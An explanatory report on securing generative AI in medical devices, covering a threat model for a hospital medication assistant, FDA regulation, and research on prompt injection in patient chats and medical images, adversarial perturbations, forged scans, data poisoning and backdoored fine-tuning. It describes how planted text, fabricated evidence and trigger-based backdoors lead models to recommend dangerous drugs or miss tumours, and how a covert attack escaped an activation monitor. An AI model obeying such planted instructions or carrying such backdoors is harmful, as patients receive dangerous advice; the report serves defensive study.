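# Securing generative AI in medical and other safety-critical products against manipulation

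## What makes a generative model in a safety-critical product open to attack

A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images or actions instead of choosing from a fixed list of outputs. Companies are building such models into safety-critical products, whose failure can kill or injure people. Some of these products draft radiology reports or help patients adjust their insulin, and others steer vehicles or control industrial plants. Many are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually supplied by another company.

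Any such product can fail by accident, but an attacker can also subvert it, making it act against its intended purpose while it appears to work normally. Attacks on hospital software are older than generative AI. Examples in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for device manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), include the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospital systems around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. A generative model can also be attacked through ordinary language, so someone who can get a sentence in front of it may not need to break any code.

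### A hospital medication assistant and its parts

A hospital AI assistant could read a patient's record and draft medication orders for a doctor to sign. This example is invented, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar product, a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes and waits for a clinician's approval.

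Suppose a doctor asks the assistant for an antibiotic order. The surrounding software assembles one long text. It begins with the system instructions, which are the developer's standing directions about the assistant's job and limits. The doctor's request comes next, along with the clinical notes, laboratory results, referral letter from another hospital and pharmacy dosing guideline that the software has retrieved. The foundation model extends this text piece by piece, producing either prose for the screen or a call to a tool, which is a function of the hospital's software such as looking up allergies or saving a draft order. The doctor sees the draft in the user interface and signs or changes it. The developer sends new model versions, instructions and guidelines through an update channel.

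| Part | Who can reach it | Attack route | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Its maker, people whose text ends up in the training data, anyone who republishes a copy | Data poisoning (planting false or crafted training material); model tampering (altering the stored parameters or the files around them) | Wrong advice on one drug, or a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger |
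| System instructions | The developer's staff; users who coax the model into revealing them | Leakage; unauthorised edits | The attacker learns the limits and can aim at them |
| Retrieved documents | Other hospitals, laboratories, patients | Indirect prompt injection (a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction); adversarial perturbation (a small, calculated change to an input, often an image) | A wrong draft for one patient, or for everyone whose order depends on that document |
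| Tools | The model itself, through its output | Misuse of excess powers after a successful injection | A wrong draft becomes a changed record |
| User interface | Staff, and anyone with a stolen login | Direct prompt injection; floods of requests | Disclosure of records; a slow or unavailable service |
| Update channel | The developer, the model's supplier, an intruder on the update server | Replacement of the model, the instructions or a guideline | Every hospital that installs the update receives the fault |

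The retrieved documents are the most exposed part because an attacker can write one without an account at the hospital. A referral letter crosses a trust boundary, where data passes from a source the product does not control into a part that acts on it. Goh and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in imported notes could reach a documentation system this way, and researchers have already shown the same effect with text inside medical images.

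Tools rarely let an attacker in, but they determine how much damage an attack through another part can do. A planted instruction can only produce a bad draft if the assistant can do nothing but save drafts, but it can change the medication list if the assistant has permission to edit it. Security engineers therefore apply least privilege, giving each component only the access and powers its task needs.

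A hospital can also install a fault that somebody else created years earlier. According to Goh and colleagues, a tampered model can keep its normal benchmark scores, so it would pass the hospital's acceptance test. Each update brings the same risk. The FDA counts update servers as part of the medical device system. A legal analysis on Mondaq lists the changes that worry the agency in generative products: new underlying models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic and interfaces. A manufacturer that rents its foundation model may not control when that model changes.

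### Why a language model has no firm line between instructions and data

Database programmers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends its own command separately from the contents of the surname field, and the database never interprets those contents as a command.

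Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, traces this to how the models work. Software first cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes which token is likely to come next, appends it and repeats. The developer's directions, the doctor's request and the referral letter all enter that one computation, where, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

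Developers put tags around documents and train models to give the developer's directions priority. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary". Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggest why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise the tag alone. The probes showed that tags and writing style affect the same internal features, and that style dominates when the two conflict. The way a passage is written can therefore override a label identifying it as an outside document.

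Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the point into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using one table for all text. The word "dose" gets the same vector in the system instructions as in the letter. Now imagine the best possible detector, which sees one such representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

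$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. The detector does no better than chance at a TV of 0, and it still errs 5% of the time at 0.9. Its error would reach zero only if the two distributions were completely separate, which a shared vocabulary makes impossible.

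A model combines information from different positions in the text through an operation called attention. Numbers computed from the untrusted letter therefore flow into the state that determines whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool. Training covers a finite number of phrasings, but an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many ways. The paper concludes that nothing inside this shared computation can guarantee that refusals and tool calls depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded.

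The theorem has limits. For raw word vectors, the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary, but for the deeper layers, where context might separate the two sources, it is an assumption. The theorem rules out a guarantee of security but doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Its security property is also weaker than what a hospital needs, because a model could have that property and still obey a plainly worded planted order. Even so, the stronger protection of making tool calls ignore untrusted text altogether is also out of reach, because it would automatically satisfy the weaker property.

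Changing the architecture can help a model separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the vectors of all data tokens, which gives the model an explicit signal of which tokens are instructions from the first layer onward. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had formally defined this separation and introduced a measure of it, and models built with the rotation scored better on that measure even without special safety training. But the rotated data still passes through the same attention layers as the instructions, and the model still has to learn how to use the signal. In May 2026, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still listed the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

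The theorem does not cover an external policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model that decides which actions may go ahead. Drawing on practice, David C also favors controls outside the model. He compared a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, so he advises limiting what a fooled model can do. For the medication assistant, this means deterministic checks, which are ordinary code that enforces a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, whatever the model outputs.

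### Safety and security

Safety engineering deals mainly with accidents. Suppose a hospital replays 200,000 past cases through the assistant and finds two drafts with ten times the correct dose. If future patients resemble past ones, that rate of one in 100,000 is a fair forecast. The hospital can consider it alongside the severity of the harm and compare it with how often doctors make the same mistake unaided.

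Past failure rates do not predict how a model will perform against an attacker, who searches for inputs that make it fail and needs only one. Security assessment is therefore based on exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can use a weakness, whereas safety assessment uses how often the weakness has caused trouble before. The FDA treats the two as separate processes because the possible harms and the factors assessed can differ, and it lists exploitability among the things that determine how much protection a device needs.

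A generative model could draft a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner because it misread a decimal point, or because someone planted an instruction in a referral letter. The doctor would see the same draft and the patient would face the same danger, but the attacker can choose the patient and make the error far more likely. Suppose the misreading occurs at random in about one in 100,000 drafts, while the planted letter works half the time. The risk for the targeted patient is then one in two. If the instruction were planted in the pharmacy's guideline instead, it would reach everyone who needs the drug. The attack is also harder to fix, because the attacker can reword the letter, whereas the misreading has no reason to come back in a new form once the developer has fixed it.

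A control can also be less effective against an attacker than against accidental errors. A fixed dose limit stops the tenfold overdose whether the cause is an accident or an attack, because it depends only on the dose. But accidental errors fall on both sides of the limit, while an attacker who knows the limit can aim for a harmful dose just under it. Testing the limit against past errors would overstate its protection against attack.

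Controls can also interfere with each other, and the FDA asks manufacturers to make sure that a measure against one kind of risk does not create another. If the assistant stopped all orders whenever a document looked suspicious, anyone able to send the hospital a suspicious document could delay treatment, which is itself a harm in safety assessment.

### Security-by-design

Security-by-design means making resistance to attack a design requirement from the start, instead of adding protection to a finished product. The case for it comes from how long and difficult it was to fix flaws in ordinary software. Pant and colleagues trace the history of the buffer overflow, in which data written into memory ends up running as code. Researchers described the flaw in the 1970s, and containing it took about three decades of changes to compilers, operating systems and processors, and finally programming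 languages that rule out the error. SQL injection followed a similar course. David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults. He fears the same will happen as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

Medical regulation has adopted the idea of secure-by-design products. The FDA published its first final guidance on premarket security in 2014, and its current text describes such a product as one "designed from the outset to be secure" within its network and throughout its life. One reason it gives is that early work can spare a manufacturer from re-engineering a device after a serious flaw comes to light. For the medication assistant, the early decisions include which outside documents may reach the model, which tools it may call, and whether to use a language model at all. David C wrote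 that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Generative medical products in late 2026

A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative.

One company's account conflicts with that. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA (2025) had cleared an UpDoc product in December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients speak or type their glucose readings, meals and symptoms. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the adjustment rule. The software computes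 the next dose from those settings, by default changing it by no more than 20% at a time. UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and does not mention a language model.

Both statements may be defensible. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, describes a conversational layer around a fixed calculator, though its author could not rule out that the announcement concerned a second, newer clearance. If the description is right, the language model never chooses a dose. The danger is that the conversation may pass the calculator a wrong fact, such as a false glucose reading, which can produce a wrong dose even if the formula is correct.

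Several other products have only Breakthrough designation, which speeds up FDA review of promising devices but does not permit sale. Mondaq lists Cognita's chest X-ray model, designated in March 2026, and Aidoc's First Read, designated in June, both of which draft preliminary findings for a radiologist. MedTech Dive also lists a tool from Modella AI that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. Harrison.ai's report drafter received the designation at the end of November. It uses the patient's history and earlier reports as well as the images, so it takes in the same kind of documents that make the medication assistant vulnerable. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16% of Breakthrough devices ever reach authorisation.

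Designated products can still affect patient care. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that radiologists in one US practice already use Cognita's models under a research protocol. The FDA also admits some generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets makers market them without prior authorisation while collecting real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

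a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that its a2z-Drafter had received certification under the EU's medical device law for detecting 182 findings on CT scans and supporting report drafting. It is doubtful whether this counts as European approval of a generative product, because the software supplies a structured list of findings from which a hospital's reporting system can prepare a draft, and the company does not call it generative. It has no FDA clearance.

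A larger group of products is not subject to device review. MedTech Dive's examples are administrative tools, commercial chatbots, and the generative wellness advice that Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. Chatbots may matter most because so many people use them. At an FDA advisory meeting, a researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used a model for mental health.

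The medication assistant may or may not be regulated as a device. Mondaq explains that under FDA guidance from January 2026, decision-support software can fall outside device regulation partly because a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. There are no rules specific to generative devices yet. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on them on 18 August, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and manufacturers had sent in hundreds of comments by early November.

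## Hidden instructions in patient conversations and medical images

Attackers can plant instructions for a medical AI product in patient chats and scans, as well as in referral letters. Researchers have run controlled prompt injection attacks using both chats and scans.

### Simulated conversations with a chatbot

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) presents 12 scenarios in which an attacker wants a chatbot to give a patient harmful advice. In five, the attacker promotes red ginseng, for instance to someone with cancer. In four, the attacker promotes oxycodone, an opioid, for complaints such as a headache or a cough. The other three involve far more dangerous uses of drugs, with meperidine recommended to a patient whose antidepressant makes it toxic, and thalidomide and methotrexate recommended in pregnancy.

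Each simulated conversation has six turns. The patient describes a complaint, and the model assesses it. The patient asks for treatment, and the model recommends one. The patient asks whether it is safe, and the model gives follow-up advice. In the attacked version, the researchers' software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. For the milder goals, the added text drew on the patient's own details. For the most dangerous ones, it cited fabricated evidence, such as meta-analyses and guideline excerpts credited to reputable bodies. The team counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment on the fourth turn.

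The study tested every scenario three times on each of three lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), both with and without the injection, for a total of 216 conversations. The injection succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). The models gave the unsafe recommendation in only 4 of the 108 control conversations. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and resisted in three of its oxycodone conversations.

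The abstract also reports success in 91.7% of the extremely harmful scenarios, but that figure probably belongs to a different group. The paper's table labels five scenarios extremely harmful, which makes 45 conversations across three models with three runs each, but the paper calculates the rate out of 36. For the high-harm group, which has four scenarios and should have 36 conversations, it calculates the rate out of 45. The overall count does not depend on the labels.

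At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the harmful advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). The models differed more at this point, with the advice persisting in 31 of 36 conversations for Gemini, 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for Claude. The attack did not cause all of the bad advice. In the oxycodone scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations ended with the unsafe advice, but 10 of 36 control conversations also ended with mildly inappropriate advice.

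In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. None of them did in the control runs. In Claude's remaining run, the injected content appeared at first, but the model then corrected itself. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds, but they show that the flagship models' safeguards could fail and that Haiku's refusals did not carry over to a newer Claude model facing the refined attack.

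### What the attacker needs in the browser

The main test assumes that the attacker's code is already running in the patient's browser, for instance in an extension. The code intercepts the patient's first message and adds hidden instructions to the beginning before it leaves the computer. The patient sees only what they typed.

An attacker in that position does not need prompt injection, because the same code could replace the chatbot's answer on the screen with any text or steal the patient's login. This part of the result is an ordinary web-security failure that would remain even if the model ignored every planted instruction. A hospital can use ordinary controls, such as restricting which extensions its staff install and which outside scripts its web pages load. Patients on their own computers are harder to protect because the chatbot's maker doesn't control the machine, though the maker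 can offer a separate app that browser extensions cannot reach.

The weakness is in the models, which recommended thalidomide in pregnancy after being given a few paragraphs of invented evidence. Invented evidence could also reach a model without any malicious code, through a retrieved guideline or from a patient who types it in to get opioids. The main control against the thalidomide error is a deterministic check that compares the proposed drug with the patient's pregnancy status.

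If that check runs on the server and blocks the order on its way to the pharmacy, it works even when the patient's browser is compromised. If it only filters the chat text, code in the browser can change the text afterwards. The check should take the pregnancy status from the medical record, because the attacker has altered the conversation.

The 94.4% is therefore only one factor in the risk to a patient:

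$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{text arrives}) \times P(\text{model follows} \mid \text{text arrives}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model follows})$$

Lee and colleagues estimated the middle factor. Their software delivered the text every time, and no clinician stood between the model and the patient. They call the models they tested medical, but these were general-purpose models without the checks that a clinical product might add.

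### Direct and indirect injection

A direct injection is in the user's message, and an indirect one is in a document or image that the model reads. Goh and colleagues separate both from jailbreaking, in which users try to get past a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The browser attack resembles a direct injection because the planted text reaches the model in the user's message, but the user is the victim, as in an indirect injection.

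The harm from prompt injection depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, tested 13 open models with both types. It graded the severity of harm in each answer from 0 to 4 and counted 3 or more as severe. Depending on the model, direct injection led to severe harm in 64% to 98.5% of cases, and indirect injection in 1.6% to 64%.

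The poisoned documents still influenced the models despite the lower figures. With Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, only 1.6% of indirect attacks led to severe harm, but 59% produced an answer of at least moderate severity. The attack often changed how the model framed or cited the evidence without changing the treatment it recommended.

These rates are rough. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe whenever its grade was unreadable, which happened in about 27% of cases. They also gave the tested model the poisoned document every time, so the results don't account for the chance that a search would have missed it.

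Defences helped unevenly in the same benchmark. One used a small model to strip suspicious commands from the user's message. It cut the rate of severe harm from direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B from 65.7% to 50.7%, the lowest rate for any combination of model and defence against direct attacks. Against indirect attacks, telling the model to prioritise its system instructions over retrieved documents cut the rate for Qwen from 7.8% to 1.6%, but raised it for Meditron-7B from 54.7% to 62.5%. The benchmark's models date from 2023 to 2025. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests newer AI agents, reports that direct attacks in medicine also succeeded more often than indirect ones across most models and frameworks.

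Indirect attacks can still be very effective against a particular target. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted text in hospital discharge letters, the kind of document a medication assistant would read. Their target was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. One attack aimed to make it recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. The model recommended it for 35 of 50 letters with one way of delivering the text and for all 50 with another, but never when the letters were clean. With the second delivery method, its answers never mentioned an instruction and read like ordinary advice.

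The other attack aimed to make the model leave out a diagnosis. Two physicians rated a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those with a missing diagnosis. Nothing in such an answer looks wrong, so a reader has to know what the letter contained to notice the omission.

The team instead looked for traces of the attack inside the model. A second model translated Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, into plain English, and a third model judged that description without seeing the letter. For one version of the omission attack, this caught 49 of 50 cases, compared with 2 of 50 when the judge read only the answer. But it caught only 7 of 50 cases of the fully covert nifedipine attack, which was also the attack that worked every time. A monitor like this could add some protection, but the hospital could not rely on it alone.

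### Instructions hidden in cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted instructions could make vision-language models, which take in both images and text, report a cancerous organ as healthy. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. They included three images each from liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photography, endoscopy and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe an image and planted the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before.

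The study covers 594 attacks on four models. It excluded a fifth, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards blocked radiology images. A licensed physician checked whether each answer reported the tumour.

| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

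The first column shows that the models miss 17% to 41% of obvious tumours even without an attack, which makes them unfit to read scans. Because of these baseline misses, the attack success rate is defined as the increase in missed tumours, 67 percentage points for GPT-4o, and not as the share of attacks that end in a miss.

The team then tried text that people easily overlook because it is tiny or has almost no contrast with its background. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, it did about as much harm as large, clear text. The Claude models were less affected by low-contrast text. Their miss rates fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus's 14% is below its miss rate without any attack, so the faint text probably had no effect on it. But a person checking the picture for planted text could easily overlook instructions that GPT-4o would follow.

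The researchers also tried three defences: a reminder to behave ethically, a second copy of the model as supervisor, and both together. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The reminder cut successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A supervisor that processes the same image also processes the planted text, so the text can manipulate it in the same way.

This threat model requires less of the attacker than the browser attack because no malicious code has to run on the hospital's computers. Hospitals receive scans from outside practices on discs and through shared servers, and someone could alter a file before it arrives. However, the experiment used single still images, and the tumours were obvious enough that a radiologist looking at the image would see them. The danger is greater if the hospital lets a model decide which scans a radiologist reads first,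 because a false "healthy" could delay the reading by days.

Text can also mislead a model when there is no attacker. Pathologists often write on their slides, and Schulz, Ferber and colleagues tested in 3,888 observations whether handwritten labels and watermarks act as accidental injections on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to heise online's *AI in medicine*, such text significantly affected the models' output.

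### Adversarial perturbations and forged scans

Attackers can change a medical image without adding any text, for instance with an adversarial perturbation. If $x$ is the image and $f$ is the model, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation is small enough that the image looks the same to a doctor. Almost anyone could write a planted sentence, which works because the model can read it. A perturbation is harder to produce because it has no meaning to a reader and the attacker has to compute it, either from the model's own parameters or from a similar model in the hope that the effect carries over. The threat predates chatbots, and in 2021 Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto showed that a single, almost invisible pattern could fool image classifiers for skin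 cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia more than 80% of the time.

A forged scan shows false anatomy, so a model or a radiologist may read it correctly and still be wrong about the patient. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used deep learning to add lung tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others. The altered scans misled three radiologists and an AI screening tool. In an authorised test, the team also intercepted and changed scans on a working hospital's network.

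Software that finds and removes text from images can stop an injection, but not a perturbation or a forged tumour. Training a model to resist perturbations won't help against a forged tumour, since the model ought to report a tumour when the scan shows one. If the scanner digitally signs each file as it creates it, the hospital can detect any later change, whether the attacker added text, a perturbation or a tumour. But signing does not protect against anything already there when the machine took the picture, such as handwriting on a slide.

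Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, compared injections and perturbations on the same 18 cases, again three for each of six kinds of image. Prompt injection succeeded 38% of the time against MedGemma, Google's open medical model, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. The ranking was different for perturbations. Those calculated from MedGemma's own parameters succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those calculated on other models succeeded against GPT-5 in 44% of cases, MedGemma in 37%, Claude 4.1 Opus in 17% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 6%.

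MedGemma's parameters are public, so a hospital can run the model on its own computers, but an attacker can also calculate perturbations directly. The authors suggest that its medical training made it more resistant to injection. A single model is weak evidence for that, and the *MPIB* results suggest the opposite. Four of the six medical models in that benchmark gave severely harmful answers to at least 94% of direct attacks, a higher rate than any of the seven general-purpose models.

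### Tests on newer models

The comparison by Shiroshima and Takemoto is also the closest to a repeat of the oncology experiment on later models, and attack success rates had not clearly fallen. The rate fell from 67% for GPT-4o in the original study to 57% for GPT-5 in the newer one, but rose from 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 69% for Claude 4.1 Opus. With 18 cases and attacks that may have differed in detail, only the Opus increase is large enough to take seriously.

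In April 2026 a German and Swiss team tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half benign moles and half melanomas. The team added the wrong diagnosis to each image as a single word, placed in a corner of the picture, in the file's metadata or in both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9% (*AI in Dermato-Oncology*, 2026). Since the models had only two answers to choose from, near-zero accuracy means they repeated the planted word almost every time.

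The usual signs of an unreliable answer were missing. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose, and repeated queries gave the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of cases. The models' other outputs, such as the lesion's location, barely changed.

This is a worst case, as the paper acknowledges, because the attacker has to know the right diagnosis to plant the wrong one. The models were also poor at the task even without the planted word. Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas in the unaltered images, so the word rarely had to override a correct diagnosis. More important, the word is a false label rather than an instruction.

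In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could detect tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. When the researchers added a visible false report to the image, every model diagnosed a tumour in every healthy brain. Text that human reviewers could not see had a median success rate of 57%, and defensive instructions to the models lowered this only to 44%. Because software can read such text even when people cannot, a hospital could run a text-recognition program on each image and remove or flag any text it finds before the image reaches the model.

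That is harder with surgical video, where genuine equipment readings already appear on the screen. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 short clips overlaid with false status messages. When the overlay stayed on screen throughout a clip, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only from 0.80 to 0.50 for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team disguised a false message about bleeding as an ordinary device reading, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised the bleeding in 50% of clips, down from 80%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised it in 93%.

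Outside medicine, resistance to planted instructions has improved much faster. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers given up to 15 attempts on a general benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 5.5% success rate against the previous Claude model, Opus 4.8, on the same test. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

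These rates do not carry over to the medical tests. The skin study used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which are only slightly older than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the general benchmark, attackers succeeded against the older two in 5.5% and 20.8% of cases, so progress between versions probably explains little of the gap. The kind of attack is a likelier explanation. Developers train models to ignore commands inside documents and images, but a false diagnosis in the corner of a picture is a statement, not a command. A model that reads medical files has to use the statements in them, and it cannot tell from the text alone which ones are true.

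## Poisoned training data and altered model weights

Hidden instructions in chats and scans reach a model while someone is using it. An attacker can also act much earlier, by poisoning the model's training data or by tampering with the weights (the stored parameters) of a finished model.

According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. Poisoning takes more preparation, and the attacker may not know which products will use the model. But one successful poisoning attack can affect every customer without any suspicious activity at the hospital.

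### Medical misinformation in web text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) first sorted the sources in The Pile, a public collection of training text, by how easily an outsider could add false material. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical papers, which has editorial controls, but a significant part comes from crawls of the open web, which have almost no such controls.

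The team then trained models on mixtures of The Pile and false medical articles written by a commercial chatbot. The main set was one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. Later models had 4 billion parameters and were trained on a much smaller share of false text. In the best-known result, reported in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

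Alber and colleagues measured harm by giving the models short, neutral openings, such as the start of a sentence about a vaccine's side effects, and reviewing hundreds of the completions by hand. The models produced misinformation without a trigger, so it could reach anyone who asked about the subject.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on two general language tests and several sets of medical questions, including MedQA, which draws on licensing exams. The medical questions cover all of medicine, so false information about one subject changes few answers.

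The team also built a screen for the models' output. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. GPT-4 reduces each generated passage to statements of this kind, and the screen flags any that have no match in a graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall) and had an F1 score, which averages recall with precision, of 85.7%. Those two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was on harmless text.

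The screen's performance depends on its graph. When the researchers tried another one, built from the US government's main medical vocabulary, the screen recognised only about 11% of true statements. It also checks only general facts, so a statement that is generally true but wrong for the particular patient would pass. And it can't detect omissions, such as the missing diagnoses that Hauke and colleagues produced with planted text.

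### The number of documents an attacker needs

If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, poisoning would become harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the fixed-share assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

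The study measured success by how much the attack raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier experiments were based on an attacker who controls roughly 0.1%. At that share, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

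The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

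Teaching a model to make a subtle prescribing error might take more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived all three main safety-training methods, but those researchers had not planted them during the initial training. A hospital therefore has no good estimate of how often a supplier's later training would remove a backdoor.

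### Poisoned fine-tuning of medical models

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model on bad medical answers and distributes it. The study used 1,200 discharge notes from a US hospital's intensive care records, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The poisoned answers advised patients against the COVID-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause bleeding when taken together, or ordered unnecessary scans.

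| Model | Fine-tuning data | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends the unsafe pair | Recommends an MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Clean | 100% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

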